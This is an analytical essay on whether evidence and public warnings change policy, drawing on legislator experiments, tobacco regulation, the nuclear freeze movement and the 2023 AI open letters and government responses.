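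Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The research made no difference, but these were weak tests because fewer than 4% of legislators tweeted in any group, and in one experiment nobody did. The experiment on the veterans' bills is more informative, though the lobbyist met only 22 members.

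The most likely explanation is that legislators discount information from anyone who openly wants a particular result. The veteran knew the subject at least as well as the staff member did, but was also asking for something. AI companies and campaign groups have the same problem when they lobby. A legislator can guess beforehand what a trade association will conclude about the cost of a safety rule, or what an activist will conclude about the chance of catastrophe. Campaigners might therefore do better to persuade a committee's own experts than to win another meeting with its chair. Voters who want something may be an exception. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which a phone call from an interest group did not move state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

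### What officials do with information about AI

The closest experiment on AI took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails offered expert information about AI. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Control emails only described the think tank. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to matter. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. This contrasts with Schiff's later finding that Congress followed public attention to AI only when the public was discussing economics, perhaps because legislators can click on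 a link without committing to anything.

Engagement here meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar, none of which shows how a lawmaker would vote. In another trial, on childhood trauma, adding economic data to an email made state legislators about 40% more likely to open it, but no more likely to click through to the policy summary or ask the researchers for help. The effect of stories may also vary by subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials on drug and alcohol problems, all limited to lawmakers who had already championed the issue.

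The think tank's emails drew more interest in states that had not yet passed any AI law, and more from legislatures with large staffs than from those that meet for only a month or so each year. Schiff and Schiff (2024) point out in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that the legislatures with the least access to information need it most but are also the hardest to reach by email.

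Officials' opinions about AI have also shifted considerably without anyone briefing them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, although surveys of this kind cannot rule out others. Officials evidently did not need to feel well informed to support regulation, since 52% said they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

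The same survey suggests that officials disagree much more about how to regulate AI than about its dangers. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms and benefits, and large majorities foresaw more surveillance and misinformation, but Democrats favoured most of the proposed rules more strongly. Another report describing the harms would not settle that disagreement. A report comparing the costs and effects of particular rules might help, provided officials had not already made up their minds.

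### Informing voters about their politicians

Campaigners who cannot persuade officials sometimes try to get voters to punish them. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues coordinated a set of randomised trials, known as Metaketa I, to test whether this works (*Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, 2019). Independent teams designed seven trials for six countries to give voters nonpartisan information about their politicians, and agreed in advance how they would combine the results. In Uganda, for instance, researchers sent text messages about how well local governments were doing.

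Overall, Dunning and colleagues found no evidence that typical campaigns of this kind change how people vote. Journals tend to prefer positive results, but the agreement to analyse these trials together meant that nobody could quietly drop a disappointing one, which makes the finding more trustworthy than one drawn from separately published studies. However, further analysis suggested that information could have more effect under some conditions, such as when it is new to voters and they can connect it to a particular politician.

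*Information and electoral accountability* (Grossman, Humphreys and Mueller, 2019) explains that elections discipline politicians only if voters know how those politicians have performed and are willing to vote on that basis. A published warning can inform voters, but it does much less to make them willing to vote on what they learn, because that depends on party loyalty and everything else they care about. A scorecard of how each legislator voted on AI bills would face the same difficulty as the text messages in Uganda. Legislators who suspect this can ignore the scorecard at little risk.

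### When somebody stands to lose

Researchers can randomly choose which mayors hear about tax letters, but not which industries oppose a bill. To study contested decisions, they have to compare many real ones, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, they used a database of the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002.

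Each issue was a proposed change in policy that a national opinion poll had asked about. Gilens and Page estimated how many people with middling incomes supported the change, and how many at the 90th percentile of income did. They also recorded where major interest groups stood, and whether the government adopted the change within four years. Then they used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the influence of each group while holding the positions of the others constant:

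chance of adoption = a + b₁ × average citizens' support + b₂ × affluent citizens' support + b₃ × interest groups' support

Gilens and Page put each group's support on a comparable scale and estimated coefficients of 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Once the model accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted, average citizens' preferences added almost nothing to its predictions. A change supported by one in five affluent people had a predicted 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% if four in five supported it. The same shift among average citizens made almost no difference. Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

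Several political scientists thought the conclusion went too far. Average and affluent Americans agree about most things, so a regression has few cases that can separate their influence on the government. Omar Bashir applied the method to simulated data and found that it tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Bashir also stressed that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 issues, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. A split at least that uneven would occur more than 40% of the time if each issue were decided by a coin toss.

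Peter Enns made a different objection. He argued that even if politicians listened only to the affluent, policy would still mostly suit everyone else, because the opinions of different income groups tend to rise and fall together. Gilens replied that this is democracy by coincidence, and that it fails average citizens on issues where they disagree with the rich, which is when they most need influence. This is a fair point about democracy, but there are few such issues, and the two groups get their way on them about equally often. The critics have the stronger argument about whether the data show the rich dominating the middle class.

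The argument over income matters less for AI regulation than one might expect. Richer people in the seven-country survey described earlier favoured safety somewhat less strongly than others, but there is no large conflict between classes over it. A conflict between a broad public and a few companies is more likely. The critics mostly challenged Gilens and Page's results for income groups, so they did less to weaken the estimate for interest groups. They also did not overturn the finding that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time.

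*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, shows this advantage of existing policy in lobbying. They randomly sampled 98 issues on which organisations were lobbying the US federal government, interviewed people on every side, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues. When it did change, it usually changed a lot, as one would expect if governments neglect most subjects for years and then suddenly attend to them.

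Baumgartner and colleagues also found only a weak connection between a side's resources and its success. A common reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other or join coalitions with poor ones, so both sides have money. They also suggest that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, many of which the wealthy won. An industry that already has the rules it wants only needs to prevent change, which takes little money when most proposals fail anyway. A researcher who looks only at present lobbying will then find that money has little effect, even though it had a large effect in the past.

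In 2023 the United States had no binding federal rules made specifically for frontier AI, so delay favoured the companies that wanted none. They could stall a bill by persuading one committee chair that it needed more study. Once a law exists, its supporters have the advantage, because companies that dislike it have to assemble a majority to repeal it or find another way around it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to value even a modest law, and companies have a reason to fight one that would cost them little at first.

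### When evidence should be enough

These studies suggest that evidence alone can change policy when an official has the power to act, the change costs little and fits into something the office already does, and no organised group would lose from it. It also helps if the official has not taken a public position and hears the evidence in person from someone with no stake in the answer. For example, a government department that already vets the software it buys might add a question about safety testing after one good briefing. Even then, the gains are likely to be modest. In a trial under favourable conditions, with willing mayors, evidence raised adoption by about 10 points.

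A law requiring companies to get a licence before training frontier AI meets almost none of these conditions. It would require a new office and funding to run it, some of the richest companies in the world would oppose it, and either chamber of Congress or the president could block it. Evidence might still be necessary, since few officials would face that opposition over a danger they had never heard of. But passing the law would also take something more, such as a sharp rise in attention to the issue, influential allies, or a leader willing to make it a priority.

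Rules that require companies to do what they already do voluntarily, such as publishing their safety plans, fall between these extremes. Such rules resemble the existing letters in the American trials, which needed only new wording. They should pass more easily than rules that require something new, and companies should fight them less. But they may also change less, unless they stop companies from abandoning the practice later.

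No experiment has combined strong evidence with an organised opponent, so the prediction for contested laws is less certain than the one for tax letters. Evidence of a possible catastrophe could get the attention of leaders who would never think about a reminder letter, but experts disagree about it far more than they do about whether reminders work. The strongest support for the awareness theory would be a case in which officials who had opposed a costly rule learned something new and then passed the rule over companies' objections, without any rise in public attention.

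## Two older campaigns: tobacco and the nuclear freeze

Two older American campaigns faced organised opponents and ran long enough for their results to be judged. Medical researchers published evidence against cigarettes while very profitable cigarette companies worked to discredit it. In the early 1980s, peace campaigners warned of nuclear war while the president was trying to build more nuclear weapons. Both campaigns won over most of the public. Binding rules came much later, and lawsuits, local votes and a new Soviet leader did much to bring them about.

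### What publication did to smokers

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared patients who had lung cancer with patients who did not. Of the 649 men with lung cancer in Doll and Hill's study, 2 were non-smokers. Of the 649 men without it, 27 were. An odds ratio expresses the difference by dividing the odds of finding a smoker in the first group by the odds in the second:

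(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

Only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, so the true figure could easily have been half or double the estimate, but chance could not plausibly explain the whole gap. In late 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice gave many of them tumours.

By 1954, about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, according to Gallup, though only about four in ten believed that it did. Cigarette sales fell 9%, from around 3,900 per adult in 1952 to around 3,550 in 1954.

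On 4 January 1954 the cigarette companies replied with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they denied that there was proof against cigarettes, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and voluntarily promised money for research. The research committee they set up mostly helped them keep the question open. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson later described the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product". The companies also reassured smokers by selling filter cigarettes, which went from about 1% of sales in 1952 to about half by 1960, when Americans were smoking more than ever.

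The US Surgeon General's report of January 1964 was much harder to dismiss. Its ten scientists reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies had been free to object to any of the scientists before they were appointed. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Cigarette sales per adult peaked in 1963 and never returned to that level.

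| Year | Event | US adults who smoked | Binding federal or state rules on the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | "Frank Statement" | about 45% | None of consequence |
| 1965 | First warning-label law, a year after the Surgeon General's report | 42% | A mild warning on packets |
| 1994 | Leak of internal documents | 26% | Stronger warnings and no broadcast advertising |
| 1998 | Settlement with 46 states | 24% | Wider marketing limits that states can enforce in court |
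| 2009 | Tobacco Control Act | 21% | Regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

The first smoking rate comes from Gallup and the others from federal health surveys, so the drop between the first two rows may not be real, but the later decline is. Smoking had halved before any federal agency gained general authority over cigarettes, which is good evidence that publishing evidence of a danger can save lives without much help from the law. Taxes and smoking bans also contributed, especially from the 1980s. But smokers who believed the 1964 report could act on it immediately, without waiting for a new law.

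### What it took to change the law

Within months of the report, the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to warn on packets and in advertisements that smoking could cause death. Congress intervened before the order took effect. Its 1965 law required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packets. It also barred the commission and the states from requiring more for several years. The evidence had put smoking on the political agenda, but the industry then strongly influenced the law's contents.

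A stronger measure followed in 1967, when the Federal Communications Commission, acting on a complaint from a young lawyer named John Banzhaf, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast messages against smoking. Sales per adult fell every year until 1970. When Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, the companies resisted less than they might have, because the ban also ended most of the free messages against smoking. Sales per adult rose again for the next few years. The ban was stricter than the 1967 ruling, but at first it seems to have done less for health.

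Local rules succeeded partly because campaigners presented smoking as a harm to colleagues and neighbours rather than a private habit. Research in the 1980s supported them by linking other people's smoke to lung cancer. California's cities were among the first to restrict smoking at work and in restaurants. The industry had defeated two statewide measures there, in 1978 and 1980, but in 1983 it spent more than $1 million trying to overturn San Francisco's workplace ordinance and narrowly lost. City councils were easy for campaigners to approach, and there were hundreds of them, which made them hard for a national lobby to watch. The companies eventually asked state legislatures for preemption laws, which would override the local rules.

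Lawsuits took longer to matter. For four decades smokers sued and the companies paid them nothing, often because they persuaded juries that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. In 1994, about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents that a former paralegal had copied reached Congress, reporters and Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. In one from 1963, the company's top lawyer had written that nicotine is addictive. Weeks before the leak became public, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

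By 1994 nearly everyone knew that smoking was dangerous, so the documents added little to public awareness of the harm. They exposed how much the companies had known, and a court can punish concealment. States also began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. This got around the argument that smokers had chosen the risk, because the taxpayers who paid the bills had not chosen it. Minnesota's case alone forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages.

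In 1998 Congress considered a bill that would have raised cigarette taxes by $1.10 a packet and given the FDA authority over tobacco. The industry spent about $40 million on advertisements against it. In the Senate, a motion to end debate on the bill won 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed. That November, 46 states reached their own settlement with the companies, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement banned billboards and cartoon characters in tobacco advertising and closed the industry's main lobbying group. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet, or roughly 20%. Economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by about 4%, which implies a fall of about 8%. Sales fell by about 6% the next year.

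The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress did so in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. By then Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush, whose administration had opposed a similar bill. Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, supported the law and had helped write it. The law was a defeat for most of the industry, and Philip Morris's rivals complained that its tight marketing rules would lock in Marlboro's lead. The law lets the FDA reduce the nicotine in cigarettes but not remove it entirely, and the agency cannot ban cigarettes.

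### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign moved much faster. Its founder, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, together and at once. Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how Forsberg persuaded peace groups to drop their demand that America stop alone. A mutual freeze would leave the two sides roughly equal, and Forsberg expected most Americans to support it. The campaign planned to win over peace organisations first, then large interest groups, then middle America through public education, and to take the issue into elections by 1984.

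The first three stages went very well. In 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, those included 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn ten states voted on a freeze and nine approved it, including California, where the vote was 52% to 48%. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the question. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

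Reagan's conduct did much to persuade people to support the freeze. He had opposed every earlier nuclear arms control agreement, and officials in his administration spoke of fighting and winning a nuclear war. By March 1982, more than half of Americans in one poll considered him a nuclear risk-taker. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that the administration's delay in announcing a proposal on long-range weapons had left a void, which the freeze's supporters filled. In Kingdon's terms, they had a policy ready when the window opened, and people could understand it without knowing anything about missiles.

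### How the White House responded

National security adviser William Clark wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important "national security opportunity and challenge". Documents Maar found in Reagan's presidential library include plans to weaken the movement by borrowing from it. One aide argued that the White House could not win over any significant part of the movement without adopting "freeze language". Another advised against mocking people whose beliefs might rest on moral conviction. Officials formed a group to coordinate speeches and press work, and they called and wrote to Wisconsin's governor before the state's vote.

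The White House also tried to divide the freeze coalition by using abortion and school prayer to separate conservative Christians from the secular activists who led the campaign (Peterson 2011, *Peace through strength*). Reagan publicly claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

Reagan's most effective reply was probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield he announced in March 1983 while the House of Representatives was debating the freeze. Its supporters could say that they too wanted to end the nuclear threat, and that their plan did not depend on trusting Moscow. Maar thinks the movement never recovered from it.

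The House approved a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983. The resolution called for talks to pursue an immediate freeze but, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, left the negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve one. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it non-binding and largely symbolic, and reported that Reagan's supporters had added a late amendment that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed that amendment but still called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed". A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

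Public concern had not yet peaked. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war seen from Kansas. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* reports that 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem in December, nearly four times as many as in July. White House staff drew up 26 ways to respond to the film. They chose to argue that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent a nuclear war, rather than deny that one would be horrible. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case in an interview right after the broadcast.

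Eleven months later Reagan won 49 states. His opponent, Walter Mondale, had endorsed the freeze, as had every major Democratic candidate, but never made arms control a central issue. Reagan had meanwhile begun to speak of wanting peace. The 24% was very high for a single issue, and far above the 1% or so who named AI in 2025, but campaigners could not sustain that concern until the election or give worried voters an obvious reason to choose Mondale. Kehler, the activist who had organised the Massachusetts vote, came to regret relying on politicians who had backed the freeze mainly to express their dislike of Reagan.

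### Whether the movement moved Reagan

The freeze never became policy, but the arms race slowed. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons. In 1992 Congress passed a law suspending American nuclear tests. Its sponsors included Mark Hatfield, one of the two senators who had introduced the freeze resolution ten years earlier. Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused.

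Wittner thinks the antinuclear movement changed policy a great deal. Reagan first declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev, who met Western peace campaigners often, said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. Leaders have some reason to flatter sympathetic foreigners, so this statement is weaker evidence than his decisions, but Wittner can also point to decisions, including a halt to Soviet nuclear tests.

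Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had worked against the MX missile as a young activist, concludes more narrowly in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that pressure from the freeze movement brought arms talks forward and hurried officials into preparing proposals. The Reagan administration had wanted to finish modernising its weapons before negotiating. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details. Knopf's earlier statistical analysis, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest contributed significantly to American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War.

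Others credit Reagan himself. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, shows that he began seeking better relations with Moscow fifteen months before Gorbachev took office. *Reagan's Plan*, a Hoover Institution review of the book, identifies a speech of 16 January 1984 as the turning point. Fischer considers the approaching election and the arrival of more moderate advisers as explanations, but thinks Reagan's own fear of nuclear war mattered most. Melvyn Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), likewise gives more weight to Reagan's wish to avoid Armageddon, his empathy and his willingness to learn than to his military buildup. Scholars who look mainly at the Soviet side reply that new leaders and ideas in Moscow determined when the Cold War ended, whatever Reagan felt. Many conservatives think the buildup forced the Soviet Union to bargain.

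Some of these explanations are compatible. Fear of nuclear war could have influenced Reagan, and the movement could have added to that fear. After an early screening of *The Day After*, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and an activist from the freeze campaign had led the film's publicity. Knopf thinks there is some evidence that the movement brought out an antinuclear streak that Reagan already had. If so, the movement was lucky that he was president, since the same pressure on a president without that streak might have improved speeches without changing policy.

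Knopf's account best fits the sequence of events. Reagan's language changed in the spring of 1982, when his staff were worrying about the freeze and before Gorbachev, the film or the new advisers could have influenced him. The movement very probably caused that change. But the same staff were recommending softer language to defeat the campaign, so the change in language is weak evidence of a change in policy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that, after the backlash, the administration also redefined "strategic stability", a central idea in arms control, to justify policies it already favoured. The treaties came years after the movement had faded, and they needed a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions.

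But even insincere concessions can have consequences. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. This "zero option" was partly an answer to European protesters. According to an article by Wittner for History News Network, a State Department official told one protester that the idea had come from their banners. Many observers thought the offer was meant to fail. Six years later, Gorbachev accepted essentially the same bargain in the INF Treaty, and it would have been awkward for Reagan to refuse his own proposal.

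### The freeze as a model for AI campaigners

The American group Irreplaceable started in August 2026 and called a national walkout for 20 October. At the start of December it launched a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze, to demand a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable much like Forsberg's: build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 election, and have binding federal rules in place by January 2030.

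Irreplaceable's appeals combine electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety with the risk of extinction, which is sensible because people respond very differently to those subjects in message tests. Its account of the past is less careful. *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But Reagan denounced the movement as a foreign plot only months after the rally, and the first treaty did not come until 1987, under a different Soviet leader.

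Critics have attacked both the nuclear freeze as a model for AI campaigns and the campaign group Irreplaceable. Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), in the conservative National Review, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the original freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week, names no donors, and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Paid staff do not make a movement fake, and the California freeze campaign of 1982 spent about $2 million on advertising. But undisclosed donors would be easier for opponents to attack than Forsberg was.

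The comparison is strongest on how to build a coalition. A freeze is easy to explain, and people only have to judge the direction of policy, not a technical design. It can attract people who disagree about nearly everything else, as the nuclear freeze attracted Catholic bishops, labour unions and retired admirals. Opponents also make much the same objection as before. Reagan said that a freeze would leave the country open to Soviet blackmail. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that a pause was undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Forsberg's answer was to make the freeze mutual. AI campaigners need an equivalent, which a halt binding only American companies does not provide.

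A mutual halt would be harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear weapons. In 1982, two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missile silos. Frontier AI is developed by private companies in several countries, and satellites can see a large data centre but not the work going on inside it. Few people in 1982 doubted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, because Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause anything comparable. The movement to pause AI is also much smaller so far than the freeze movement was. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds of people joined a march in November 2026.

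The most important difference between the nuclear freeze and AI may be funding. Congress had to vote for Reagan's buildup every year, so opponents could win by blocking part of it. In 1985, Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted. AI companies raise their own money and can carry on unless a law stops them, so they have the usual advantage of the status quo. They also sell products that many people like, as the tobacco companies did.

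Tobacco is the closer precedent in that AI companies, like cigarette makers, employ many of the experts who understand the product, and their internal records could matter as much in court as the Brown & Williamson papers did. But the states that sued over cigarettes could show judges decades of hospital bills. People who say a chatbot harmed their child can bring a similar case, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Giving up AI also would not protect a person from such a catastrophe the way giving up cigarettes could protect a smoker.

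## The 2023 open letters and the government response that followed

The first large public warning about AI after ChatGPT's release was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it in March 2023. Early signers included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023). The letter eventually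 had 31,810 signatories.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Unlike the pause letter, it did not ask for any particular law or action by companies, which made it easy for executives to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

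### What governments did

No company paused, and no government ordered one to. Britain had published a policy paper at the end of March that left AI to existing regulators. When the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research.

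Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement in full on 26 October. He told listeners not to lose sleep over extinction and noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but said leaders still had to act when the developers themselves were worried. He would not "rush to regulate", because he did not see how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test new models.

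The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration promising to study the risks together. Delegates agreed that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Sunak also won support for an expert panel modelled on the one that reviews climate science, and the panel later produced the International AI Safety Report. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to identifying and managing the risks of their models.

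President Biden went a little further. Two days before Bletchley he signed Executive Order 14110, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises as covering safety, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. Most of it instructed federal agencies. The main rule for AI developers required them to tell the government when they were training a very large model, and to share the results of their safety tests. The rule applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The total is roughly:

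operations = number of chips × useful operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

With 10,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer would need about 290 days to reach the order's general reporting threshold, but only seven hours to reach the biological one. Training GPT-4 probably took about a fifth of the computation set as the general threshold. The order therefore covered largely the same future models that the pause letter's signers wanted to stop, but it only required developers to report on them. The requirement was binding, but officials could not use it to block a release.

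The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has stricter rules for the most capable models. The EU began drafting it well before either letter, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT drew attention to such models.

### How much the letters caused

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the pause letter worked. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes him as saying he never expected an immediate pause. He said he had wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he credited the letter with prompting Senate hearings. That goal is easier to meet than the letter's, and he described it six months after the companies had ignored the original request. The hearings followed the letter, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which had tens of millions of users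 by then. Senators would very likely have wanted to question its makers even without the letter.

British researchers had been lobbying ministers about catastrophic AI risk for years, with little effect. ChatGPT let ministers try the technology for themselves, which probably opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. The letters' organisers used that window in the spring of 2023, although the arguments had not suddenly improved.

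The dates also limit how much of the British response can be credited to the extinction statement. Britain had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce before the statement came out. On 24 May, six days before its publication, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed "existential threats". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked the executives at that meeting why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Either he had seen the statement early, or TIME's two sources confused the order of events. In both cases, he was interested in the subject before the statement was published.

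Sunak also had advisers who shared the concern. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had published a widely read essay in April about the race to build "God-like AI". His appointment does not clearly support either side of the argument, because the essay was itself a published warning.

Winning votes seems to have had little to do with Sunak's decision to hold the AI summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, thought the summit unlikely to win many votes and suggested that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office, saw it as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought Sunak sincerely believed the issue mattered. Leaders are more likely to act on a warning that gives them something useful to do than on one that only asks for sacrifice.

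Most of the documentary evidence in Washington points to the influence of advisers. A letter from the Republican side of the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's reporting that staff at RAND, a research organisation, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rule. The letter adds that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The committee's Republicans disliked the order, but this is a specific claim about documents. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

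The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticizes these connections but concedes that they do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Advisers may have attracted the funding because of views they already held. Either way, this route to influence was less visible than an open letter and did not depend on the public.

Biden met his science advisers about AI twice and raised it at two cabinet meetings, according to The Independent. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said in an AP report carried by Fortune (2023) that if Biden had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The White House was already preparing the order when the film came out, so Reed's anecdote is better evidence of Biden's mood than of what caused the policy.

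The letters probably made it respectable for a head of government to talk about extinction, and they helped make safety the theme of Sunak's summit. Without them, the British and American governments would probably still have acted on AI in 2023, but Britain might have concentrated on jobs, copyright or economic growth. There is much less reason to think the letters shaped Biden's order.

### The reversal

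Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Existing policy is usually hard to overturn, but Congress had never written the order's reporting rule into law, so Trump could end it on his own.

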